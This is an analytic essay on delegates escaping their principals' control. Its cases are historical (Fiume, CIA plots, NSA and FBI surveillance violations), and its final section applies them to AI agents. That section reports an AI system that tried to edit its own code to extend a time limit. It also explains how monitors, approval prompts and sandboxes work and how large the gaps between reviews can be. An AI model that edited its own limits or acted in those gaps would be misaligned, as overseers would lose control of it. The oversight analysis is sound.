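Italy had faced a similar revolt in 1919 over Fiume (now Rijeka, Croatia), an Adriatic port that Italian nationalists wanted and Italy's wartime allies refused to hand over. On the night of 11 September, the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio set out for the city with 186 soldiers. Troops ordered to stop him, by gunfire if necessary, cheered him and joined his column. He arrived with at least 2,000 men, and the Italian general in command let him in. D'Annunzio was a private citizen by then, so the delegates who overstepped were the soldiers who followed him.

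| | Manchuria, 1931–32 | Fiume, 1919–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | About 985,000 km² | About 30 km² |
| Foreign powers | Did little | Insisted that Italy give up the city |
| Monarch | Urged caution, mostly in private | Called a council that backed the prime minister |
| Next election | Governing party lost its majority | Nationalists won only a handful of seats |
| Result | Puppet state | Government removed D'Annunzio by force |

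Prime Minister Francesco Nitti also had weak control over his army, which was loyal to the king and resented rapid cuts and suspended promotions. He ordered a blockade of Fiume within a week but soon relaxed it because he feared a public backlash. Soldiers kept deserting to Fiume until D'Annunzio had about 9,000 men and nowhere to house more. Nitti heard rumours that D'Annunzio had sent assassins to kill him.

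*Inadvertent Expansion* explains the different outcomes mainly by foreign pressure. Italy owed its allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion and still needed American credit, and President Woodrow Wilson would not give way. The sanctions that Japan's ministers feared never came. That explanation is persuasive, but geography also helped the Italian government. D'Annunzio's target was small and surrounded, so he couldn't advance any further, and the government could wait while he governed badly and the public lost interest. In Manchuria, delay gave the army time to take more cities.

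By November 1920 a new prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, had agreed with Yugoslavia to make Fiume an independent state, and parliament approved the treaty by overwhelming majorities. D'Annunzio refused to leave. Giolitti sent in the army and navy on Christmas Eve, a date he chose because few people would be reading the news, and this time the troops fought. Each side suffered a few dozen casualties. On 26 December the battleship Andrea Doria fired two shells at D'Annunzio's palace, and he gave up two days later.

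Giolitti thought D'Annunzio was still too popular to punish, and the poet retired to Lake Garda at the government's expense. Benito Mussolini had visited Fiume several times as a journalist and studied how D'Annunzio ruled it. Less than two years later, Mussolini marched on Rome and took power.

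## Secret agencies and unclear authorisation

Japan's ministers knew at once that General Hayashi had sent his brigade into Manchuria without permission. By contrast, a US Senate committee questioned more than 75 witnesses in 1975 and still could not establish whether anyone above the CIA had approved its attempts to kill Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro.

Congress began investigating after The New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Senator Frank Church led the Senate's inquiry and Representative Otis Pike led one in the House. Church compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant", meaning that it had escaped the president's control. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998), a history by the CIA's historian, reports that Pike privately agreed at first.

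### How plausible deniability works

Plausible deniability originally meant running a secret operation so that other countries could not prove American involvement. The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) describes how officials extended the practice to protect presidents within their own government. A president would state an aim in strong but general language. A small group of senior officials, the Special Group, then reviewed the CIA's proposals so that the president did not have to. People who reported to him used euphemisms and wrote little down. If the operation became public, he could say that nobody had told him, and the files would contain nothing to disprove it.

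Like mission command, this left the method to the subordinate. But a Prussian officer was supposed to report any departure from his orders, while a CIA officer protected his superiors by not reporting. If he had misunderstood them, they had no chance to correct him.

The committee called the practice absurd. The CIA had to tell a president enough for him to understand what it proposed, but little enough that he could deny it later. If he understood the hint, his denial would be false. Otherwise, he had not approved the proposal.

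A hint is also weak evidence of what a leader wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 leaders in 100 want a foreign ruler killed and the other 90 only want him out of power. Nine of the first group and 54 of the second tell the CIA to "get rid of" him. Only nine of the 63 leaders who use those words want a killing, so an officer who hears them should put the chance that his leader does at one in seven. If he has the ruler killed, he will probably have gone against his leader's wishes, though he can quote the words in his defence.

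Written instructions did not settle such doubts. Under its basic directive for covert action from 1955 to 1970, the CIA was to counter and discredit "International Communism". The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to examine the CIA, described directives like this as broad delegations that did not focus on particular methods.

### Who approved the plots against Castro

Between 1960 and 1965 CIA officers tried several ways of killing Castro. They prepared poisoned cigars, sent poison to Cuba through American gangsters, and on 22 November 1963 gave a poison pen to a Cuban who wanted Castro dead. The Church Committee traced approval only part of the way up:

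| Official | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Richard Bissell, head of covert operations until early 1962 | Authorised the gangster plot but did not tell the White House |
| Richard Helms, his successor | Did not tell his director about the gangster plot until August 1963, and then implied that it had ended long before |
| Allen Dulles, CIA director until late 1961 | Approved "thorough consideration" of Castro's "elimination" in 1959 and probably authorised the plots of his time |
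| John McCone, Dulles's successor | No sign that he knew of the plots that took place during his term |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | Heard about the gangster plot in May 1962 from officials who wrongly told him it was over |
| Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson | Too little evidence that any of them approved, and none at all for Johnson |

The case against Eisenhower and Kennedy rested on a guess by Bissell. He testified that he had briefed Dulles "circumlocutiously" and assumed that Dulles had told both presidents in the same way. A president could have approved the plot this way only if Dulles had understood it, gone to him privately, and made himself understood through hints. If the chances of these were 80, 50 and 50 percent (again invented), the chance of all three would be 20 percent. Helms added that plausible deniability ruled out this kind of private visit. Dulles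 and all three presidents were dead by 1975, and the surviving advisers denied that the presidents had known.

Witnesses also disagreed about what phrases such as "dispose of Castro" and "knock off Castro" had meant. McCone maintained that they referred to replacing the Cuban government, while Helms took such language as permission to kill. Helms testified that the CIA had been asked to get rid of Castro and that there were "no limitations put on the means". A senator recalled the English king who asked who would rid him of Thomas Becket, the archbishop his knights then murdered. Helms agreed that a CIA director might take such a remark as presidential authorisation. He added that officers would have found it very difficult to discuss assassination with a president, and that they felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

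Not every CIA officer shared Helms's reading. His own assistant testified that it had never occurred to him to treat the attorney general's forceful words as permission for murder. Bissell thought that an assassination needed formal and explicit approval, though he believed Dulles had given it. In 1970, President Nixon pressed Helms just as hard to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, but Helms had by then decided against assassination and did not infer permission for it. An officer's interpretation of a president's demands thus depended partly on what he was already willing to do.

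The officers broke a clear procedural rule, though their best defence is that no president had banned assassination. The expanded Special Group that supervised operations against Cuba in 1962 required the CIA to submit its plans in "nauseating detail", according to one description. William Harvey, who ran the gangster plot, reported to that group and never mentioned it. He said it had been too early to tell McCone, the new director, in April 1962 and too late by August, when Harvey had decided to end the plot. Harvey and Helms also argued that they did not need to ask McCone because Dulles had already approved the operation. The committee called this "floating authorization" and rejected it, since a new director might judge differently.

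Leaders who learned of the CIA's work on assassination did not forbid it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, heard in early 1961 that the agency was developing a general ability to assassinate, and raised no objection. When CIA officials told Robert Kennedy about the gangster plot, he was angry that they had not consulted him, and insisted that they do so before using gangsters again. He did not tell them that assassination was forbidden, so an official could reasonably conclude that he objected to the lack of consultation rather than to assassination itself.

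### Congo and Chile

The evidence of a president's approval is stronger for the plot against Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of independent Congo. On 18 August 1960 Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Lumumba at a meeting of the National Security Council. One staff member present believed he had heard an order to kill, but others did not remember one. A week later the Special Group agreed not to rule out "any particular kind of activity" that might help remove Lumumba. The next day Dulles cabled the CIA's officer in Congo that "removal" was an urgent aim, and the CIA later sent poison. Nobody used it, and Lumumba's Congolese enemies killed him in January 1961.

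In the best-documented case, the Church Committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it made no formal finding because the minutes were ambiguous and some testimony contradicted the inference.

In Chile the president's aim was clear, but it was unclear which methods had been authorised. In September 1970 Nixon told the CIA to stop Allende, by a military coup if necessary, and to keep this from the officials who normally reviewed covert action. General René Schneider, who commanded the Chilean army, opposed any coup, so two groups of officers in contact with the CIA planned to kidnap him. At about 2 a.m. on 22 October an American military attaché delivered three submachine guns to one group. Six hours later men from the other group stopped Schneider's car and shot him with handguns when he resisted. He died three days later.

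Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, testified that the White House had ended the coup effort on 15 October. CIA officials testified that it had continued with White House approval. The CIA's record of the 15 October meeting partly supports the officials, because it describes Kissinger postponing one general's coup but asking for continued pressure on Allende. However, middle-level officers sent the submachine guns without consulting even the CIA official in charge of the programme.

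The CIA also had trouble controlling its own delegates. When it warned the first general's group to wait, an associate answered that the group had already decided to go ahead. In 1961, after American officials had given pistols and carbines to dissidents plotting to kill the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo, the CIA tried to call off the plot. The dissidents replied that the killing was their own affair, and they shot him that May.

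### What the committees said about the "rogue elephant"

Haines quotes the finding of Pike's committee that the CIA, "far from being out of control, has been utterly responsive" to instructions from the president and his national security adviser. The committee also found that presidents had at times forced covert actions on a reluctant CIA. Pike later said that the CIA had never done anything the White House didn't want.

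The Church Committee found the system of command and control "so ambiguous that it is difficult to be certain at what levels" officials had known about and authorised assassination. It accepted that the CIA might have acted without authority, or that a president might have given an order and successfully hidden it. It still held presidents responsible, because they should have known. Its final report described the intelligence agencies as "the Presidents' to use and sometimes to abuse", which is very different from describing them as out of presidential control.

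The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Pike's committee examined covert actions from the previous ten years, a period that began after most of the Castro plots, and concentrated on large operations that needed money and approval from outside the CIA. The Church Committee examined murder plots that a handful of people had deliberately kept out of the normal process. Presidents clearly wanted Castro and Allende gone, and the CIA was pursuing their aims, but that doesn't settle whether it stayed within its bounds in choosing the means. Pike's statement that the CIA never did anything the White House didn't want is too sweeping, as the agency's poison store shows.

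### The toxins that the CIA kept

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where it also stored some for the CIA. In May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom in a vault in one of the agency's buildings.

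Nathan Gordon, the chemist responsible, explained his actions at the Church Committee's hearings on the discovery, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1976). He had first drafted a plan to move the CIA's stock to a private laboratory. His chief, Sidney Gottlieb, rejected the plan, and Gordon told the Army that the CIA was leaving the project. Someone at Fort Detrick then telephoned to offer the shellfish toxin back before the Army destroyed it. Because the toxin had been so costly to produce, Gordon accepted after discussing the offer with two colleagues, and none of them told their superiors.

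Helms, who was director in 1970, and Thomas Karamessines, his head of covert operations, testified that they had wanted the stocks gone. Karamessines said he had told Gottlieb to get rid of them. Gordon said he never received such an order, and would have been "a darned fool" not to search the vault if he had. He had read the White House announcements, but decided that they applied only to the military and that shellfish toxin was a chemical, not a biological agent.

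These arguments are weak. Nixon's second announcement dealt specifically with toxins, and Gordon admitted knowing that the Army was about to destroy this toxin. He never asked a lawyer. Edward Schantz, a former Defense Department scientist, told the Church Committee that the president's directive plainly covered shellfish toxin. But the committee's counsel recalled Helms saying that the directive was too secret to show to lower-level CIA employees, including the people who handled these weapons.

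Gordon overstepped more clearly than the men who plotted against Castro. The president had set a limit, and nobody has produced evidence that the president or the CIA's leaders secretly wanted the toxin kept. Gordon's claim that he didn't understand the limit is a weak excuse, since he could have asked. But his superiors made it easy for him to overstep. They had kept the order from the people who had to carry it out, and nobody had inventoried the vault. Only two or three officers at a time had clearance for the project, so hardly anyone could have raised an alarm. The toxin came to light only after a later director, William Colby, had repeatedly told staff to report questionable activities.

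### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a programme against domestic political groups, on the authority of its director, J. Edgar Hoover. The programme began with the Communist Party and spread to the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, tried to get people fired, and encouraged rival groups to fight. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape and a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

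FBI agents were mostly obedient during COINTELPRO. Field offices proposed actions, and headquarters approved more than 2,300 of them. Hoover, the FBI's director, was the delegate who escaped control. He told some attorneys general and Eisenhower's cabinet about parts of the programme but never gave them a full account. He closed it in April 1971, weeks after activists burgled a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent its files to newspapers.

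### What the reforms changed

Congress had often preferred not to know what the CIA was doing. According to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page, the CIA's director offered in 1973 to brief Senator John Stennis, chair of the Armed Services Committee, on a major operation. Stennis told him to go ahead with the operation, "but I don't want to know."

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 was aimed directly at plausible deniability. It barred the CIA from spending money on covert action abroad unless the president had found the operation important to national security and reported it to Congress. This decision by the president is called a finding. Pike's committee wanted the president to certify each operation in writing and the CIA's director to give notice within 48 hours of its start. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, and President Ford banned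 political assassination by executive order. The House created its own permanent committee in July 1977. A 1980 law required intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", though presidents could limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders.

Presidents found ways around these rules. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran before President Reagan had signed a finding authorising it. He signed one in December to approve the shipment retroactively, and his national security adviser later destroyed it. Congress learned of the arms sales from press reports almost a year after the shipment. In response, a 1991 law required findings to be in writing and barred them from authorising actions that had already taken place.

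With a signed finding, investigators no longer have to guess whether hints like Dulles's were clear enough. A reluctant officer can also demand the signature before he acts. But a finding can be as broad as the old directives, and the committees rely mainly on the CIA to tell them how it carries the finding out.

### The detention programme after 2001

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed an authorisation for the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat. It did not mention interrogation. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved ten harsh techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. White House officials gave policy approval. The programme as a whole was therefore authorised far more clearly than the Castro plots.

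The Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of the programme in December 2014. The study found that the CIA had held at least 119 people and used the harsh techniques on at least 39. Its officers sometimes exceeded even what the government had authorised. At least 26 of the people held did not meet the president's standard for detention, and interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 detainees without approval from headquarters. One officer, without any lawyer's approval, threatened a prisoner with a pistol and a power drill.

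The study's other main charge was that the CIA had misinformed the people who were supposed to supervise it. The study examined 20 cases that the CIA had often cited as successes and found the agency's account of each one wrong in a fundamental respect. The CIA had used such cases to persuade the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that the techniques saved lives. It first briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees in September 2002, after interrogators had already used the techniques. It did not brief the rest of the Senate committee until September 2006, hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

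In its reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had managed the early programme badly and had too rarely held officers responsible. It conceded that some of what it had told others was wrong but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled them. It also maintained that detainees who underwent the techniques had provided useful intelligence, but said it was impossible to know whether other methods would have obtained the same information. The committee's Republicans objected that the study's staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The staff relied on millions of pages of CIA records, which are good evidence of what the agency wrote to its overseers but weaker evidence of intent.

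Even the president's knowledge remained in dispute. The study found no CIA record of anyone briefing Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, when interrogators had already used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. CIA records from 2002 mention a decision not to brief him. But Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had discussed the techniques with the CIA's director and approved them that year, and the CIA cited this in its reply. Under the reforms, the president had signed off on the aim, but investigators still had to rely on his recollection to learn whether he had approved the methods.

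Overseers share responsibility for what they approved, but their approval is weaker evidence of control when the delegate supplied the facts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president, the lawyers and Congress kept formal authority over the programme while the CIA held much of the real authority. Because their approvals rested on bad information, they do not show whether an honest briefing would have led them to stop the programme.

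### Stakeknife

Britain had a similar problem with the agents it ran inside the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In December 2025, Operation Kenova, a police investigation, published its final report on an army agent codenamed Stakeknife. He belonged to the IRA unit that interrogated and killed suspected informers. His handlers twice took him out of Northern Ireland on holiday while the police wanted him in connection with a murder conspiracy. Kenova also concluded that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had known about him earlier and in more detail than it had claimed.

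No law at the time stated which crimes an agent could commit to keep his cover, so handlers had to decide how much to tolerate. In 2021 Parliament passed a law that requires written authorisation for an agent's crimes and prompt notice to an independent judicial commissioner, but it does not list any crimes that officials may never authorise.

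## Surveillance systems that outran their legal supervisors

From May 2006 to January 2009, a computer program at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, broke a court's rule every day. CIA officers usually knew which rules they were bending, but the NSA later said that nobody there had understood the whole system. The program ran daily while judges reviewed it about every three months, which makes it the closest historical parallel to AI agents that act faster than people can check them.

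### The court and its suspicion rule

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after the Church and Pike inquiries, to approve spying inside the United States. Its judges also sit in ordinary federal courts. They meet in secret and normally hear only the government's side. The people whose records the government collects don't know about it and cannot complain, so the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, which depends on such complaints, hardly exists here.

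After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. From 24 May 2006 it did so under court orders, which the government had to renew about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Each day, telephone companies sent the NSA call records showing which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone had said.

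Nearly all the records concerned people who were not suspected of anything, and that alone would ordinarily have been enough for a judge to refuse. The judges agreed because the government promised to restrict access. Under a rule the government itself had proposed, NSA analysts could search the records for a phone number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on facts they could state, that it was linked to a terrorist group.

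### The alert list

Before the court became involved, the NSA had built an "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared each day's new records with the list and notified the analysts of matches. They could investigate a number's contacts further only if the number had passed the suspicion test. But the daily comparison was also a search of the records, so the test applied to it as well.

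The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had approval on 15 January 2009. The software was therefore checking the other 15,900, or 89 percent of the list, in breach of the court's rule.

The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the rule covered only "archived" records, meaning records already in certain databases, whereas the software checked records as they came in. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Under it, the NSA could have avoided the rule whenever it chose, because it decided where to store the records and when to archive them.

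The U.S. government's *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009) disclosed that a second tool, in addition to the alert list, had been searching the records since May 2006, usually running automatically in support of other tools. Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched for 2,373 foreign numbers without checking them against the suspicion test, "without being aware they were doing so".

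The NSA retrained the 31 analysts and changed the software so that users had to deliberately switch on access to the telephone records. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched for five more unapproved numbers. Then, between December 2008 and January 2009, two analysts searched for 280 unapproved numbers even though the NSA had fully introduced the new software.

### Why the reviews missed it

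Each time the government asked for a renewal, it had to report on how the NSA was applying the rules. In its first report, in August 2006, the government stated that the alert list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had passed the suspicion test. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the draft, and every later report up to December 2008 gave much the same description.

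Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that the people who checked the report had understood its terms differently. He also admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. In an internal review in June 2009, the NSA found no single cause and blamed a lack of shared understanding among its operational, technical and legal staff. It reached almost the same conclusion about a sister programme that collected internet records.

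In economic models of delegation, such as Alonso and Matouschek's, the delegate knows the facts and the principal does not. In this case, neither the court nor the NSA knew what the agency was doing, so the NSA would have misinformed the court even if it had been completely honest.

More frequent reviews would not have helped much, because the court would have received the same wrong description each time. The error came to light after 32 months because Justice Department lawyers asked how the system worked. They attended an NSA briefing on the telephone records and emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood the alert list, as the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States* (2009) recounts. The government notified the court on 15 January 2009. The NSA shut down the list nine days later, on 24 January, according to the U.S. government's *Report of the United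 States* (2009).

### What the court imposed

On 28 January the court demanded to know who in the government had been aware of the problem, and raised the possibility of contempt. In his order of 2 March, Walton punished nobody, but he found that the NSA had violated the rules so often that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively".

Walton let the NSA keep collecting the records because the government insisted that they were vital to national security, but he required the government to get the court's permission for each search. It could search without permission only to prevent an imminent threat to life, and then had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to check the data and test repairs.

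He also asked for evidence that the programme was worth having. In almost three years it had produced 275 reports for the FBI, and the government had cited three preliminary investigations that resulted from them. Walton required officials to swear that they had tested every technical fix and found that it worked. He had good reason, since in another case an NSA filter against excessive collection had failed from the day its site opened.

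The NSA's review found further problems. The agency had been putting search results into a database that other intelligence agencies could open, and in July 2009 the court ordered weekly reports on what the NSA shared (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). In September the court let the NSA approve numbers for itself again. That month, the NSA reported several more cases of mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid, 2014). Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, made it public.

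### Overstepping without intent

Disobeying a limit means knowing that it applies and deciding to cross it. General Chernyaev knew he was supposed to wait before attacking Tashkent. The 31 NSA analysts also overstepped, but if they did not know which records they were searching, they cannot have been disobeying the court.

The alert list is a less innocent case. The NSA's lawyers had allowed unapproved numbers on it, partly because the agency did the same with intelligence it collected under other powers. Walton suspected that this habit, rather than confusion over the word "archived", was the real cause. But the NSA did apply the suspicion test before investigating a number further, which is when its staff said they thought the rule began to apply. The evidence suggests that the lawyers were careless and accepted a convenient reading, and that many others did not know.

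The difference matters because most of the controls that worked on governors and generals worked by influencing their choices. A threat of dismissal can deter an officer from disobeying, but it can prevent an analyst from breaking a rule by accident only by making him more cautious about everything. Choosing more loyal staff does not help either. To prevent such accidents, someone has to work out what each rule requires of each part of the system.

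According to the NSA, its review team of engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff drew a diagram of the whole system in 2009, listed every requirement, and checked each component against the list. For a hypothetical system with 20 components and 30 rules, a team would have 600 combinations to check. Each new component would add 30 more and each new rule 20, so a completed review can be out of date within months.

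An organisation can reduce this work by enforcing a rule where it keeps the data. In February 2009 the NSA installed a block to stop automated tools from reaching the telephone records and analysts from tracing the contacts of unapproved numbers. If no tool can get around such a block, engineers need to check the rule only once. But software can check only whether somebody has marked a number as approved, not whether that person had good reason for suspicion.

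### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court instead reviewed the agencies' procedures and could approve them for up to a year at a time.

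When an American writes to one of these foreigners, the government collects that message too. FBI staff could search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 they could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

The FBI broke these limits on a large scale. According to Lawfare, the surveillance court found in 2018 that the FBI's procedures did not meet the legal requirement to record searches for Americans, and an appeals court agreed. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches, with the problem worst in late 2020 and early 2021. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, listed baseless searches for protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress.

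Some improper searches happened because the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data by default, so staff could do it without meaning to. In June 2021 the FBI began requiring users to choose to include the data, and required a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches. That autumn it began requiring staff to write down why they were searching for an American before they could read the results.

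The number of searches for Americans then fell steeply:

| Year to November | Counting repeated searches | Counting each search term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | about 2.96 million |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | not given | 57,094 |
| 2024 | not given | 5,518 |
| 2025 | not given | 7,413 |

The figures for the last three years come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the rest come from earlier editions. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* repeats the count of unique terms for 2022.

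### How much of the fall was real

In its figures for 2022, the FBI stopped counting repeated searches for the same term. The old figure for 2021 is therefore not directly comparable with the new one for 2022, but the change makes little difference to the trend. Between those years, searches fell by 94 percent on the old count and 96 percent on the new one.

An unusual set of FBI searches in early 2021, covering about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims of foreign hackers, further exaggerated the fall. Without those searches, the old count for 2021 would have been about 1.5 million, and the drop to 204,000 would still have been 86 percent. The new default, the written reasons and the lawyers' approvals were introduced within a few months of each other, so the yearly totals cannot show how much each contributed.

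The way the FBI counts batches makes the later figures harder to interpret. If one search term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows that lawyers approved 62 batches in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the following year. Part of the fall in counted searches for Americans, from 57,094 to 5,518, may therefore have come from running fewer mixed batches, which left fewer search terms about foreigners in the count.

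The quality of the searches also improved, though not steadily. Justice Department auditors found that 1.8 percent of the searches they had reviewed by April 2023 broke the FBI's standard. The figure rose to 4.2 percent a year later, then fell to 1.1 percent in September 2024 and 0.9 percent in March 2025. These rates depend partly on which offices the auditors visited, and one office had a rate of 11.6 percent.

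In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which wrote many of the FBI's new procedures into law. It requires a lawyer to approve any batch of searches, regardless of size, bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and makes the Justice Department audit every FBI search for an American. Of the first 4,732 searches audited, 31 (0.7 percent) broke the standard.

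A later report by the government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the FBI's compliance at 98.5 percent, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Error rates between 0.7 and 1.5 percent would mean about 50 to 110 improper searches in 2025, far fewer than in 2021.

The board also worried that FBI staff had become reluctant to make proper searches. ODNI attributes the lower numbers partly to individual caution. Staff can get into trouble for a needless search, but nobody may ever notice if they fail to make a useful one. The German army created the opposite incentive by blaming inaction more than error.

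### The searches that nobody counted

The official figures leave out an unknown number of searches. A filter in one FBI system let users pick a person from a menu and read that person's messages with a foreign target. Justice Department officials learned about it in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits. In February 2025 they concluded that each selection was a new search and not just a way of sorting old results. The FBI switched the filter off, but the department had no access to the past data needed to check whether the searches had been proper.

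The court's 2025 opinion does not support the Brennan Center's strong claim that the FBI was evading the law. Government lawyers took about six months to decide whether the filter ran searches, so the people who built it may well have overlooked the question. Even so, the searches bypassed the required written reasons, approval and audits, which were the safeguards Congress was relying on.

The 2025 opinion describes similar failures elsewhere. An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already tracking under a presidential order, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does. The government maintained that its internal policies closed the gap, but the judge was not fully convinced. At the FBI, a coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments, and the bureau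 wrongly kept about 72 million items.

On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools to fit the rules on searches, according to the American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times. These tools are harder to excuse than the first filter because the agencies had already been clearly warned. It remains unclear how serious the problem was because the opinion is still secret. The government missed the legal deadline for publishing it in September, according to Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). It had still not released the opinion in late October, when Laperruque's *Why is the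 Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) accused it of breaking the law to hide misconduct.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the court's existing orders remain in force. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can lawfully continue until 17 March 2027. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first, and have long sought to require a warrant before anyone searches the collected data for an American.

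A warrant requirement would have a judge decide before each search, as Walton's order did in 2009. That may be practical for a few thousand searches a year, but it would be much harder for the collection itself, which had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval ends.

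## AI agents that act between reviews

The NSA's alert list made the same comparison every day, so an engineer who understood it could have predicted what it would do next. AI agents are harder to predict because they choose their own steps. A user supplies a goal, and the agent decides which files to open, programs to run and websites to visit.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a demonstration video showed the model formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even booking the court takes several small steps. A language model turns the request into a plan and writes a first action, such as opening the club's website. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action. If the club has nothing free at six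 o'clock, the model may choose seven or a more expensive club without asking the user.

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does. An agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Like a Prussian general, the user delegates the choice of method along with the work, but usually without the years of shared training.

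### Where people check an agent's work

Companies test a model before they release it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

Users can set limits before a task begins, such as which folders the agent can open or how much computing time it can use. These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

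While the agent is working, approval prompts can make it wait for the user's permission before a risky step such as deleting a file. Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, also check the agent's actions. Some block suspicious actions immediately, and others only examine the record later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both kinds of monitor among the AI company's checks on agents that its own staff use, along with sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Sandboxes are closed computing environments meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. People can also read the agent's logs after it has finished.

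Passi and Singh argue that builders favour approval prompts because a prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. Better agents can make this problem worse, because people stop looking closely at one that nearly always works.

### How many actions fit between reviews

If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, day and night, and its user checks the log once a day, the agent can take up to 8,640 actions before anyone looks. The table gives the same calculation for other review cycles. The speed is an assumption, not a measurement of any real agent.

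| Time until someone looks | Actions by then |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 |
| 1 hour | 360 |
| 1 night (8 hours) | 2,880 |
| 1 day | 8,640 |
| 1 week | 60,480 |
| 90 days, as with the surveillance court | 777,600 |

Reviewing an agent more often does not remove the time people need to respond to an alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm at once, but the person on duty needs two minutes to open it and three to decide what to do, an agent that acts every ten seconds will take another 30 actions before the order to stop arrives. It may need only one action to make a payment or delete a file.

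Reading the log is also slow. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 8,640 actions would need 24 hours to check one day's work by one agent. Reading a random 1 percent takes about 15 minutes, but the sample has only a 1 percent chance of including a particular harmful action. If the log contains 50 harmful actions, the chance of finding at least one is about 40 percent.

Requiring approval for every action would keep an agent from acting between reviews by slowing it to human speed. If each decision took 30 seconds, the agent could take 2,160 actions a day, and people would have to approve them around the clock. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review everything.

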